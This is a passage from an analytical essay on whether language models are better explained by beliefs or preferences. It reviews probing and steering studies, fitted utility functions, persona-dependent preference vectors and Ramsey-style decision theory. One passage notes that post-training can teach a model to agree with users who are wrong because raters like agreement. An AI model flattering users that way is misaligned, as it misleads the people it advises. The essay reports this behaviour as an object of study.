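Llama adapted much faster. That doesn't make it irrational, since an observer who allowed for changes in the mean would adapt quickly too. When the mean switched back and forth several times, Llama adapted faster and faster, as such an observer might. But if we can choose the observer's assumptions after seeing what the model does, we can make almost any behaviour look Bayesian.

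The activations for different means lie along a curve. The researchers first steered the model by moving its activations in a straight line, halfway from those for a mean of 300 to those for 700. The mean of Llama's predictions rose to about 500 as intended, but their spread became much too large. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100. The activations clearly influence the prediction, but a crude change to one part of the estimate also disturbs the rest. Odd side effects from steering don't necessarily show that a model has no coherent estimate, because the researchers may have pushed the activations somewhere that corresponds to no estimate.

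This experiment can't separate an estimate of the source from a forecast of the next number, because the mean and spread are the same for both. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, used some sources that do separate them. They tested six open models on 40 hidden Markov models, including 30 they designed, which were unlikely to have appeared in the training data. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters. Linear probes recovered the correct belief states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer. For two of the four families of sources, the activations carried more information about the belief state than the true next-letter probabilities did.

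The researchers also changed the activations at the last ten letters to match the belief state for a different text. The predictions then fitted the new belief state better than the one the actual text supported, whereas inserting a random belief state did not move them towards that target. The inserted estimate therefore overrode the other 19,990 letters, which were still in the context window. However, this worked best in the final third of the layers, where the model has little processing left in which to use the earlier text again. In a related test, changes to earlier layers wore off and the original prediction returned, possibly because later layers drew on the text again.

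There are other reasons for caution. Every belief state implies a next-letter forecast, so the changes may have worked through the forecast alone. Probes also did surprisingly well on letters from much simpler sources, which suggests that general structure in the activations inflates the fit. The models also didn't fully use what the probes found. Qwen 3.5, for example, typically predicted about as accurately as a rule that uses only the last four or so letters.

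### Estimates in ordinary prose

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, moved the test from strings of letters to something closer to English. A teacher model, Gemma 2, wrote 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each while being steered at every token in one of eight directions, which formed a ring. At each token, the direction had a 95 per cent chance of staying the same and a 2.5 per cent chance of changing to each of its neighbours, so it lasted about 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a student model with 110 million weights on the documents, without any information about the directions.

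Because the experiment fixed these chances, an ideal observer's beliefs could be calculated at every token. A linear map from the student's activations predicted the observer's probabilities with an R² of 0.49. The direction the map rated most probable was correct for 57.7 per cent of tokens, compared with 76.2 per cent for the ideal observer and 12.5 per cent for guessing. Unlike the student, the ideal observer knew exactly how the teacher chose its words.

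Much of this success may not involve tracking changes. Jerpelea trained a second student on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, and this student did almost as well on the original documents, with an R² of 0.41. Both students could recognise traces of the current direction in the text, but only the first had learned which directions follow which. The two did equally well on the part of each document before the first change, where that knowledge doesn't help.

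The experiment also shows how easily memory can be mistaken for something more. When Jerpelea averaged the student's activations for each direction, the eight averages formed a ring in the right order. But just after a change of direction, the activations may still contain traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour, and that alone would produce a ring. When Jerpelea used only the tokens before the first change, the ring disappeared from the two main dimensions. A search through the other dimensions still found one, and the correct order fitted better than any of the 2,519 alternatives. Jerpelea didn't change the student's activations, so we don't know whether the student uses this structure.

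Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, let the hidden variable be something a reader would care about. As Llama 3.1 read short stories, they asked it after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was, on a scale from 0 to 10. They took the average of the possible answers, weighted by the probability p(i) that Llama gave to each:

y = (1/10) Σᵢ i · p(i)

The ratings followed the plot. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero tumbled into a hole and rose again when he rescued the creatures trapped there. A linear probe could predict the ratings from Llama's activations as it read the story without being asked any question, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering towards sadness also raised the anger ratings, and such side effects were larger between emotions that were close together in the model's ratings.

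Bigelow and colleagues call y the model's belief, but it isn't a credence. When Llama is asked how happy a story is, y is 0.5 whether the model splits its probability evenly between 0 and 10 or puts it all on 5. So y doesn't show whether the model is uncertain between two extremes or certain that the story is moderately happy. The study provides good evidence that the model keeps an up-to-date assessment of a story, but much less evidence about how it handles uncertainty.

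### Two senses of "belief"

A belief state is a set of probabilities, whereas to believe something is to take it to be true. An observer who assigns a probability of 0.57 to source A doesn't take it to be true that the source is A. At most, the observer has a credence of 0.57 that it is. So even if good predictors have belief states and language models are good predictors, it doesn't follow that language models have beliefs.

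Even if these probabilities are credences, they may be about text rather than the world. A model continuing a pamphlet by someone who thinks the Earth is flat needs to estimate what the author thinks, and the actual shape of the Earth hardly matters. The theory adds to this difficulty because, as Shai and colleagues point out, infinitely many hidden processes could produce the same text, so the text can't determine which of them an estimate is about. They choose one description by the probabilities it gives to all possible future text, which makes the estimate look like a very thorough forecast of words.

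Herrmann and Levinstein's reply that tracking the truth can help a model predict text also applies here. In Othello, any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position allow the same future moves, so the belief state corresponds to the position on the board. The reply is less convincing for Llama's estimate of a mean, which we can describe equally well as a forecast of the next number.

Belief states also seem too easy to have. A short program can apply Bayes's rule to sources A and B, but few people would say that it believes anything. If the definition implies that the program has a single, very simple belief, I think most readers would take that as a reason to doubt the definition.

 

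A belief plausibly has to guide more than one kind of output. Suppose the numbers in Llama's prompt were rising temperatures from a freezer. A model that believed the freezer was failing should predict higher readings and also warn the user about the food. Sarfati and colleagues and Balcells and colleagues measured only predictions of the next number or letter, so they found estimates but did not test whether those estimates guide other kinds of output. Smolin and Wilder did find one number that predicts many kinds of output, but they inferred it from the outputs. An experiment would connect these findings if it located that number in the activations and showed that changing it changes all those outputs together.

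### Is a belief state a compressed memory?

A defender of memory can accept every result so far and call the belief state a compressed memory. The definition that Teoh and colleagues use even encourages this. A summary b of the past is a belief state if, for every quantity f that depends on the future,

E[f(future) | b] = E[f(future) | past]

where E is the expected value. A complete transcript passes this test, since it contains everything the past reveals. The definition alone therefore can't favour belief over memory. The argument needs the *smallest* summary that passes, which merges "x x y" with "y x x".

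Even the smallest summary is information kept from earlier input, so it is a kind of memory. In the two-source example, a model could keep a count of two x's and one y. But we can't get a prediction from that count without knowing how the sources behave. If source B produced x with probability 0.7 instead of 0.4, the same count would give source A a probability of 0.47 instead of 0.57. To predict the model's output, we also have to know what it treats the letters as evidence for.

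Simplex (2025), the research organisation where Shai works, adds that the shape formed by the belief states comes from updating, and is not present in the training sequences or in the source that produced them. Someone who thought of the small transformers as stores of sequences could describe this fractal once it had been found, but would have had no reason to predict it.

The best evidence on the other side is that transformers often fail to treat different pasts as equivalent when they lead to the same situation. Teoh and colleagues trained a standard transformer on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. Its preferred next turn was legal every time in one test, and 97 per cent of its routes between new pairs of places were valid. They then gave it pairs of different routes to the same junction, with the same destination ahead. A model with a true map would continue identically in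 every case, but the transformer did so in only 65 per cent. Adding a training objective meant to encourage belief states raised this to just 71 per cent. In the remaining cases, predicting what the model will do next requires knowing the record of how the taxi reached the junction, as well as where it is now.

### The sense in which belief comes first

These experiments support primacy in mechanism better than any other kind of primacy. The theory predicted which numbers the activations should contain, and researchers largely found them, first in toy models and then in ordinary ones. A memory explanation predicts that activations contain information about the past, but not in that form. The experiments only cover estimates of what lies behind the text in a single prompt, so they provide little evidence about facts in the weights, such as the capital of France.

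The case for treating belief as the primary concept is weaker for prediction. When a model is close to optimal, its belief state predicts the output as well as the whole history does, and is a much shorter summary. The taxi route example shows how much this depends on the model being close to optimal.

Sarfati and colleagues studied base models, so the estimates they found arose in pretraining, before any training on ranked answers. If such an estimate counts as a belief, then some beliefs form before any preferences that post-training instils. Hofweber and colleagues could still reply that an estimate formed only to predict text doesn't have truth as its standard.

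These results don't show that belief explains choices better than preference does, because the models had no choices to make. A model that assigns a probability of 0.57 to source A might accept an even bet on A or refuse to gamble, and its belief state doesn't determine which.

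## Preference as the rival starting point

Suppose someone offers a model an even bet on source A, and the model gives A a probability of 0.57. To predict whether it will accept, we also need to know whether it prefers a small expected gain to a certain outcome. We could treat this preference as a detail to add to an explanation based on belief, or we could start with preference, explaining what a model does by what it favours and using its beliefs only to explain how it pursues that.

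### Stated, revealed and intended preferences

A model's *stated* preferences are its answers when someone asks which of two options it prefers. Its *revealed* preferences are those we infer from what it does, such as which of two tasks it completes when it may do only one. Developers also intend a model to have certain preferences, such as for honest answers over flattering ones, and use post-training to instil them, though this doesn't always work.

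A model's intended, stated and revealed preferences can differ. The developers of a travel assistant might intend it to favour whatever suits the user. The assistant might say that it has no preference between trains and planes, but recommend the train in 80 of 100 conversations where both suit the user equally well.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a related gap in GPT-4o. When asked outright, GPT-4o may deny valuing people in one country above people in another, but its answers when asked to compare many pairs of outcomes imply that it does. By the paper's definition, these answers are stated preferences too, because the researchers asked which outcome the model would prefer and nothing happened as a result. The conflict is therefore between GPT-4o's general and particular statements, and neither kind shows how it would act.

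To instil preferences in a language model, developers often train a separate reward model to predict how highly people would rank an answer. The reward model's scores work much like utilities, but Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing them with the language model's own values.

### Fitting a utility function

A single choice is weak evidence of a preference, because the model might choose differently next time. Researchers therefore ask about each pair of options several times and look for numbers that reproduce how often the model picks each one. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utility of an option o varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(o), with variance σ²(o), and that the language model picks x over y whenever x's utility happens to be higher. If the utilities follow independent bell curves, this happens with probability

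P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Economists call this a random-utility model.

The outcomes in the study include receiving a horse, a kayak and ten dollars. Suppose their average utilities are 1.4, 0.8 and 0.2, each with a variance of 0.18 (these numbers are invented). The language model should then choose the horse over the kayak with probability

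Φ( (1.4 − 0.8) / √(0.18 + 0.18) ) = Φ(0.6 / 0.6) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84

The kayak should beat ten dollars equally often. For the horse against ten dollars, the difference in utility is 1.2, which gives a probability of Φ(2), or about 0.98.

Researchers infer the utilities from the model's choices, adjusting the averages and variances until the formula comes as close as possible to the observed frequencies. Some patterns of choice cannot be fitted well. If the model picked the horse over the kayak 84 per cent of the time and the kayak over ten dollars 84 per cent of the time, but picked the horse over ten dollars only half the time, no averages and variances would fit all three results. Researchers can therefore measure how coherent the preferences are by testing how well the best fit predicts new choices.

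The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Adding 10 to every average leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every average and every standard deviation. We therefore can't compare the raw utilities of two models, but we can compare how they rank options.

A good fit to a utility function also doesn't show why the model chooses as it does. A program that always picked the option that came first alphabetically would fit perfectly, because alphabetical order has no cycles. A model that picked whatever it *believed* a helpful assistant would pick might also fit very well.

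### Motivation, training and moral status

The oldest argument for starting from preference is the Humean theory of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. On this theory, belief alone does not move anyone to act. Someone who believes her house is on fire will run out if she wants to live, but she may run in if she wants to save the cat. Opponents think some beliefs, such as the belief that she ought to keep a promise, can move a person to act without a desire.

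The theory has some appeal for language models, because a large model has information about almost everything, and its aims determine which information matters. A model looking up trains to Lyon may have many beliefs about the city's restaurants, but none of them affects the answer. To predict the answer, it helps to know first what the model is trying to do.

But desire needs belief just as much, so the Humean theory gives preference no priority. The theory also fits language models imperfectly, because we need preference to explain which answer a model gives but not why it answers at all. A person who wanted nothing would presumably do nothing, whereas the software picks a next token whatever the model prefers, and would do so even with an untrained network.

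Another argument is that post-training rewards outputs. When people rank two answers, the algorithm receives only the ranking, so it can't reward an opinion that never shows up in an answer. Post-training therefore directly changes which outputs the model favours, which is very close to the definition of a preference. If raters like agreement, for instance, a model may learn to agree with users who are wrong without changing its beliefs.

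This argument proves too much. It would also imply that people have no beliefs, because evolution rewarded only behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein's reply about text prediction applies here too, since tracking the truth can help a model produce answers that raters like. The argument does give a reason to expect that a model's answers sometimes follow its preferences when these conflict with its beliefs.

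Moral status gives a different kind of reason to be interested in preference. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that one important view of what can be harmed appeals to the satisfaction of desires, although consciousness may also be necessary. On this view, thwarting a being's desires harms it, but giving it a false belief does not necessarily do so. Anthropic included a welfare assessment in the system card for its Claude 4 models. Eleos AI, an organisation run by the philosophers Robert Long and Patrick Butlin, did part of the assessment. Daily Nous (2025), a philosophy news site, quotes the overview, according to which Claude showed "consistent behavioral preferences". It tended to avoid tasks that might help someone do harm, and to favour creative work, helping people and philosophical discussion.

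If a model's preferences might matter morally, that is a good reason to study them, but a concept's moral importance has no bearing on how much it explains. Pain matters more morally than digestion, for example, but digestion may better explain why someone fell asleep after lunch.

### What ChatGPT wants

Whether ChatGPT wants anything depends partly on what wanting is. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman hold a view they call objective interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the best theory of its behaviour includes them. Commenting on an essay by the blogger pauldfr, Goldstein compares desires to tectonic plates. On his view, whether plates exist depends on whether the best geological theory includes them, and that depends on whether they help explain what geologists observe. Psychologists observe behaviour, so beliefs and desires must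 help explain behaviour to be part of the best theory. Goldstein and Lederman call their view objective because they hold that desires which pass this test are real mental states, not just a convenient way of talking.

Such a theory might explain why language models sometimes use new names to refer to new things, a behaviour that Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*. This behaviour is hard to understand if a model only passes on what people have written, like a photocopier, but it would make sense if the model had beliefs, desires and intentions.

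On this approach, we would find out what ChatGPT wants by comparing the desires that might explain a conversation. Suppose a user shares a business plan, and ChatGPT praises it but points out an arithmetic error in the costs. A desire to please the user explains the praise but does not explain the correction very well. A desire to help explains the correction, and also the praise if encouragement is useful. A desire to produce probable text is compatible with both but gives us no reason to expect either. If the user then asks for a harsh review and ChatGPT provides one, the desire to help seems an even better explanation.

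Goldstein also treats each conversation as a separate agent, so different personas can want different things without any agent being inconsistent. Dung and Thormann (2026) survey role-play views, on which it is useful to describe the output in terms that would fit a character, but the language model itself lacks genuine mental states. For preference in the functional sense, it matters more whether the desires we ascribe predict what happens next than whether they are genuine.

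If objective interpretationism is right, the best explanation of what ChatGPT does may well include desires. But the theory admits beliefs by the same test and gives neither priority.

### How coherent are the choices?

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. Each prompt described two outcomes, labelled A and B, and told the model to reply with one letter. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and combined the results.

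More capable models chose more decisively and contradicted themselves less. One form of contradiction is a cycle, such as choosing the horse over the kayak, the kayak over ten dollars, and ten dollars over the horse. If each choice were a coin toss, two of the eight equally likely results would be cycles, or 25 per cent. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. A fitted utility function also predicted new choices more accurately for larger models, and linear probes could recover the utilities from their activations.

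The researchers then looked at choices under uncertainty. An agent that maximises expected utility and gives $0 a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 1 should give an even chance of either a utility of 0.5. Larger models came closer to this standard, including when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election roughly matched the average utility of individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

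This last result is usually taken as evidence about preference, but it also involves belief, because the weighted average requires an estimate of how likely each candidate is to win. A test of whether models value some things as a means to others involves belief too. It used 20 scenarios in which one starting situation was more likely than another to lead to a good outcome, for instance 70 per cent against 20 per cent. Larger models' utilities for the starting situations more closely reflected the outcomes likely to follow. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion *less* likely. Belief about what causes what therefore seems to be part of the explanation for preferences like these.

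The utilities also predicted some free choices. One question asked which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston the model would save from a fire. On questions like this, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is impressive if there are many options, but it leaves up to four answers in ten unexplained.

The most widely discussed result concerns exchange rates between lives. The researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country,

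U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives matched one Japanese life. A logarithmic curve is fairly flat, however, so a modest difference in utility can turn into a large number of lives. Suppose that a is 0.5 for both countries, and b is 0 for the United States and 1.15 for Japan. One Japanese life then has a utility of 1.15, which takes e^(1.15/0.5), or about ten, American lives to match. If a were 1 for both, the same difference of 1.15 would correspond to only about three. The ratio is worth worrying about, but it is a consequence of the fitted curves and not something that GPT-4o said.

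Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had similar utilities, even across model families, and they suggest that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. If they are right, many preferences form before anyone ranks an answer, so preference doesn't necessarily come last in training. But their suggestion also supports memory as an explanation. GPT-4o discounted future money hyperbolically, meaning steeply over the first few months and more gently after that, as people tend to do. A model might have learned this pattern, and much else about what people want, from text that people wrote.

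### A preference vector

Choices alone can't show whether a model represents options as good or bad before it chooses between them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such a representation in Gemma 3 (27 billion weights) and Qwen 3.5 (122 billion). They measured each model's revealed preferences by showing it two tasks at a time and having it choose one to complete. The pool of 6,000 tasks included mathematics problems, fiction, everyday requests and harmful requests.

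From these choices they fitted a utility for each task, using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. They then recorded the model's activations x at the end of each task's description and trained a linear probe to predict the utility:

predicted utility = w · x + b

The researchers call the list of numbers w the preference vector. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left one topic out of the training and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

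A probe might predict the utilities this well just by detecting the type of task. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained another probe on a text encoder, a separate model that summarises the content of text as numbers, and it predicted the utilities less well. They also wrote ten-sentence biographies for the model to adopt and changed only one sentence, for example from finding talks about AI fascinating to finding them painfully dull. Out of 50 tasks, the one that matched the changed sentence showed the largest shift in the probe's score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. The task stayed the same, so its content can't explain the shift.

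The strongest evidence comes from steering. The researchers added the vector to Gemma's activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. As the steering went from strongly against a task to strongly in its favour, the chance that Gemma chose it rose from about 1 to about 99 per cent. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. The researchers chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, so the exact percentages are less certain than the effect itself.

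The same methods produced no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's. A probe can predict a choice very well without identifying something that causes it. Gilg and colleagues don't claim that their direction is the only one in Gemma that tracks preference.

These results on Gemma support preference as an explanation of mechanism about as well as the steering results support belief states. In both cases, researchers read an estimate from the activations and changed it, and the output changed accordingly. In Gemma the output was a choice between tasks, which belief states alone don't predict.

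### How far the vector transfers

The researchers also gave Gemma six personas, each in a prompt of about a paragraph, including a mathematician, a slacker who avoids effort and an evil character who enjoys causing harm. A probe trained on the default assistant made predictions that had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's preferences, although the assistant's own preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with them. A probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have done slightly worse than guessing. For every pair of personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's choices better than the similarity of their preferences would suggest.

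Another test compared harmful requests with harmless versions on the same topics. The researchers inserted an answer that carried out the request and read the assistant's probe at the end of it. The harmful version scored 4.52 lower on average under the assistant persona, but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. The text encoder's probe still scored the harmful version lower. The reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only after the inserted answer. In the other combinations they tried, the difference shrank towards zero without changing direction.

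The vector also steered all six personas' choices, moving the chance that a persona chose the steered task from about 5 to 95 per cent on average. When the researchers steered the evil persona towards a harmless task, it chose that task against its prompt, which suggests that the vector does more than make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

Still, transfer between personas was far from complete. When a probe trained on one persona was applied to another, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the new persona's choices, but 0.67 with the original persona's. The probe therefore still predicted mostly what the original persona would like. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average correlation with a new persona's preferences from 0.49 to 0.71.

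The probe barely transferred when the researchers trained a sadistic persona into Qwen's weights. The table shows the correlation between the probe's predictions and the tested persona's preferences.

| Model | Persona used to train the probe | Persona under test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Assistant | Assistant | 0.87 |
| Gemma | Assistant | Evil, from a prompt | 0.24 |
| Qwen | Assistant | Assistant | 0.94 |
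| Qwen | Assistant | Sadist, from further training | −0.10 |
| Qwen | Sadist, from further training | Assistant | 0.05 |

The tests of prompted and trained personas used different models, so they don't establish that only prompted personas share the machinery behind their preferences. In a smaller Llama model, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant beat the similarity baseline for all eleven characters that other researchers had trained into the weights. The failure in Qwen could be due to that model's size or design, or to how extreme the sadist was.

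### Choices that change with the question

The main objection to starting from preference is that a model's choices depend on how someone asks. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argued this in their 2025 paper *Randomness, Not Representation*, which examines attempts to measure the cultural values of language models. As Gilg and colleagues summarise it, the format of the question substantially affects what researchers measure.

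Averaging a model's choices across both orders of the options can hide how much the order affects them. Suppose a model chooses the horse over the kayak 90 per cent of the time when the horse comes first, and 50 per cent of the time when it comes second. The average is 70 per cent, which the random-utility formula would treat as a mild preference with some noise. That may be a fair estimate of how much the model favours horses, but any actual conversation presents the options in only one order, and the order makes a difference of 40 percentage points. A model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent between all options, even though its choices would be completely predictable from the order.

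Mazeika and colleagues also translated the question into six other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded it, relabelled the options and placed it after long software logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions in both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. This is good evidence that the preferences are not an accident of one prompt. It is weaker evidence that individual choices are stable, because two options with similar utilities can swap places without much effect on a correlation across many options. Every version also asked for a choice between two options, so the tests couldn't show what would happen with a different kind of question.

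Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, did compare different kinds of question. They gave six models a person's description of what they wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. One question asked for the most that the person would pay for an item. Another presented two offers and asked how much the price of the second would have to change for the person to find them equally good. If U(x) and U(y) are the dollar values of the two items, and p and q are their listed prices, the answer should be

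[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

For example, suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $400 for flight x, which costs $300, and up to $340 for flight y, which costs $280. The person would gain $100 from x and $60 from y, so y would have to be $40 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model gives $90 when asked directly for that discount, no single set of values fits its answers. Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers to reduce random variation and still found large inconsistencies, particularly between the two kinds of question.

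However, the models in this study were judging on someone else's behalf. An answer about what a person would pay is an estimate of that person's preferences, so it is more like a belief about the person than a preference of the model's own. The study therefore gives only an indirect reason to doubt that models have stable preferences, and at least as good a reason to doubt that they have coherent beliefs about the people they advise. It also suggests that utilities fitted to one kind of question may not predict the answers to another.

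A defender of preference can reply that human preferences depend on the question too. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, most people chose a safe medical programme over a risky one when the question described the results as lives saved, but chose the risky one when it described the same results as deaths. People also often choose the safer of two bets and then put a higher price on the riskier one, which resembles the mismatch that Ford and colleagues found. Many psychologists conclude that people construct some of their preferences when asked, rather than recalling them, but we don't infer from this that people have no preferences.

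The reply is reasonable, but human preferences also have a stable core. Ford and colleagues cite research showing that people's preference cycles occur mostly among options they value about equally, and that gross violations are rare after allowing for random variation. The low rate of cycles in large models suggests that they may also have such a core, at least when the format stays the same. But to the extent that a model constructs its preferences in context, an explanation of its choices has to begin with the context. Preference would then be a useful summary of the context's effect, but a less convincing place to start. Belief has the same problem, since wording can also change a model's factual answers.

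### Does partial transfer weaken the case for belief?

The argument for starting from belief relied on the claim that preferences vary with the persona more than beliefs do. Preferences did vary a great deal across Gemma's seven personas, including the default assistant, and no two had a correlation above 0.51. But the prompts were mostly about tastes. The mathematician's prompt, for example, describes a love of proofs and a dislike of creative writing, but gives no unusual opinions about the world. A prompt for someone who thinks that the Earth is flat would presumably change the model's factual answers more than its choice of tasks. The study therefore doesn't show that preferences vary more than beliefs.

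Partial transfer somewhat weakens the case for belief as an account of mechanism. If each persona had its own machinery for preferences, belief would be the better candidate for explaining the model as a whole. But Gemma's prompted personas seem to share part of the way they score options, so an explanation based on preference can take the same general form for all of them. Partial transfer matters less for prediction, because the personas don't share the scores themselves. To predict what the evil persona will choose, we still have to find out what it likes, and the assistant's preferences don't help with that.

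Another result from Gilg and colleagues may be harder to reconcile with belief as the starting point. Their preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, although they never trained the probe to do so. They tested only facts that the models reliably got right, and true statements scored higher in both models. In Gemma the gap was 1.9 times the typical spread of the scores. When Gemma played a compulsive liar, the gap reversed and was almost as large, at −1.84. They also cite a 2025 study in which Lu, Song and Wang found a single direction in a Qwen model that controls judgements of both value and truth.

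Some directions that look like signs of belief may therefore track what the persona prefers to say. The evidence is inconclusive, because the text encoder's probe separated true from false statements about equally well, and an instruction to lie could reverse its scores too. Lying reliably also requires keeping track of the truth, so if Gemma does so, something else in its activations presumably still represents which statements are true.

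## Telling belief and preference apart in the same choices

A single choice rarely separates a model's beliefs from its preferences, so it is little help if one direction in the model's activations tracks both truth and preference. For example, a model might order a kidney test for a patient because it put the chance of disease at 30 per cent and treated a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. It would also order the test if it put the chance at 60 per cent and treated the two mistakes as equally bad.

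To see why, let p be the model's credence that the patient is ill, and let a missed case be r times as bad as a false alarm. Skipping the test has an expected cost of p · r, and ordering it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The test is worth ordering if

p · r > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1/(r + 1)

The threshold is therefore 20 per cent when r is 4, and 50 per cent when r is 1. Economists call this an identification problem, because we can't tell from the data which combination of belief and preference produced the choice. Watching the model decide about more patients doesn't solve it, because if we doubled the odds that the model gives every patient and halved r, all its decisions would stay the same.

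A bet can help tell belief and preference apart. Suppose the model gains 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point if not. If p is the model's credence that the patient is ill, the expected gain is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 33.3 per cent. A model with a credence of 30 per cent should decline the bet, and one with a credence of 60 per cent should accept it.

This works only if a point is worth the same to the model whether or not the patient is ill. Suppose the points can be exchanged for treatment, so the model values them twice as much if the patient is ill. It should then accept the bet whenever p is above 20 per cent, so its acceptance again doesn't tell us whether p is 30 or 60 per cent. Accepting a bet is a choice, so we can't learn about beliefs from it without assuming something about preferences.

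### Deriving belief from preference

In 1926 Frank Ramsey described a way to measure a person's beliefs and preferences together, using only her choices between gambles. The method relies on propositions he called ethically neutral, meaning that whether they are true doesn't matter to her in itself. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* sets out the order of the derivation. We can illustrate it with Nadia, who would rather spend a weekend in Lyon than in Lille.

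1. **Find an even chance.** Offer Nadia a choice between two gambles on a coin. One gives her Lyon if it lands heads and Lille if it lands tails, and the other swaps the cities. If she thought heads more likely, she would want Lyon to go with heads. If she doesn't mind which gamble she gets, her credence in heads is 0.5.
2. **Measure her utilities.** Give Lyon a utility of 1 and Lille a utility of 0. If Nadia is indifferent between Dijon for certain and a coin toss between Lyon and Lille, Dijon has a utility of 0.5. By tossing for Lyon or Dijon, we can find a city with a utility of 0.75, and so on.
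3. **Measure her other beliefs.** Suppose that city is Annecy, and that Nadia is indifferent between Annecy for certain and a gamble that gives her Lyon if it rained in Oslo yesterday and Lille if it didn't. Her credence that it rained is then 0.75.

The second step depends on a piece of algebra that MacBride and Marion (2019), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, work through. If Nadia is indifferent between "a if heads, d if tails" and "b if heads, c if tails", the equal chances cancel out and leave U(a) − U(b) = U(c) − U(d). Coin tosses can therefore show that two differences in utility are equal. In the third step, if she is indifferent between b for certain and a gamble that gives her a if q is true and c if it is false, her credence in q is

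cr(q) = (U(b) − U(c)) / (U(a) − U(c))

Leonard Savage's theorem, which Wilder calls the most prominent of its kind, also starts from preferences but derives probabilities before utilities. If Nadia would rather bet on rain than on snow for the same prize, she thinks rain is more probable. If she would be equally happy to bet on rain or on drawing one of 30 winning tickets out of 100, her credence in rain is 0.3. Once we know her probabilities, we can work out her utilities from her choices between gambles.

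Both derivations assume that Nadia can rank any two options and that her rankings never form a cycle. Savage also needs the sure-thing principle, under which the choice between two acts shouldn't depend on cases where both have the same result. People often violate this principle. He also assumes that a prize is worth the same whatever happens, which fails for the points that pay for treatment. Ramsey needs ethically neutral propositions, a notion philosophers have often questioned.

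A language model may meet these conditions less well than a person does. The largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested rarely chose in cycles, but when the kind of question changes, models also give answers that no single set of values fits. Herrmann and Levinstein also pointed out that bets are a problem because a model can't receive money and may not care about it. Partly for this reason, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about what a model's utilities are.

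### Does this make preference primary?

A person who is completely indifferent to everything could still be certain that it is raining, which suggests that a credence is more than a pattern in someone's preferences. Ramsey's formula can't measure her certainty because she doesn't mind whether she gets Lyon or Lille, so both have the same utility and the formula divides by zero. The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek make this objection using a Zen monk who has no preferences.

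Ramsey seems to have aimed to measure belief. *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* stresses his remark that we need a "purely psychological method of measuring belief". He thought telling someone how strongly to believe a proposition would be unhelpful unless we knew what a belief of that strength was. We can work out the temperature from the height of mercury in a thermometer, but temperature isn't a kind of height.

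The order of Ramsey's steps also makes it hard to treat preference as more basic than belief. He first establishes a *belief*, that heads is as likely as tails, because he needs it to measure Nadia's utilities. He then uses the utilities to measure her other beliefs. Preferences provide all the evidence, but the explanation of each choice involves both concepts from the start. These derivations therefore support the view that preference is more basic only for someone who already thinks a mental state is just the choices that reveal it.

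### Treating preference as a kind of belief

In 1988 David Lewis argued that the opposite reduction, which treats wanting something as believing that it would be good, can't be right for an agent who follows the usual rules of probability and decision theory. If it were right, a model that favours trains would just have a high credence that taking the train would be good for the user, and we would need only one concept.

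Here is a simplified version of his argument. Let A be the proposition that the user takes the train, and let G be the proposition that it would be good if the user did. If desire is belief, the strength of the model's desire for A must always equal its credence in G. Suppose both are 0.4, and the model's credence that at least one of A and G is true is 0.7. The model now learns that at least one of them is indeed true. Its credence in G rises to

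0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57

But its desire for A should stay at 0.4. In the version of decision theory that Lewis uses, an agent's desire for A depends on how good things would be if A were true. The new information rules out only cases where A is false, so the desire doesn't change and no longer matches the belief.

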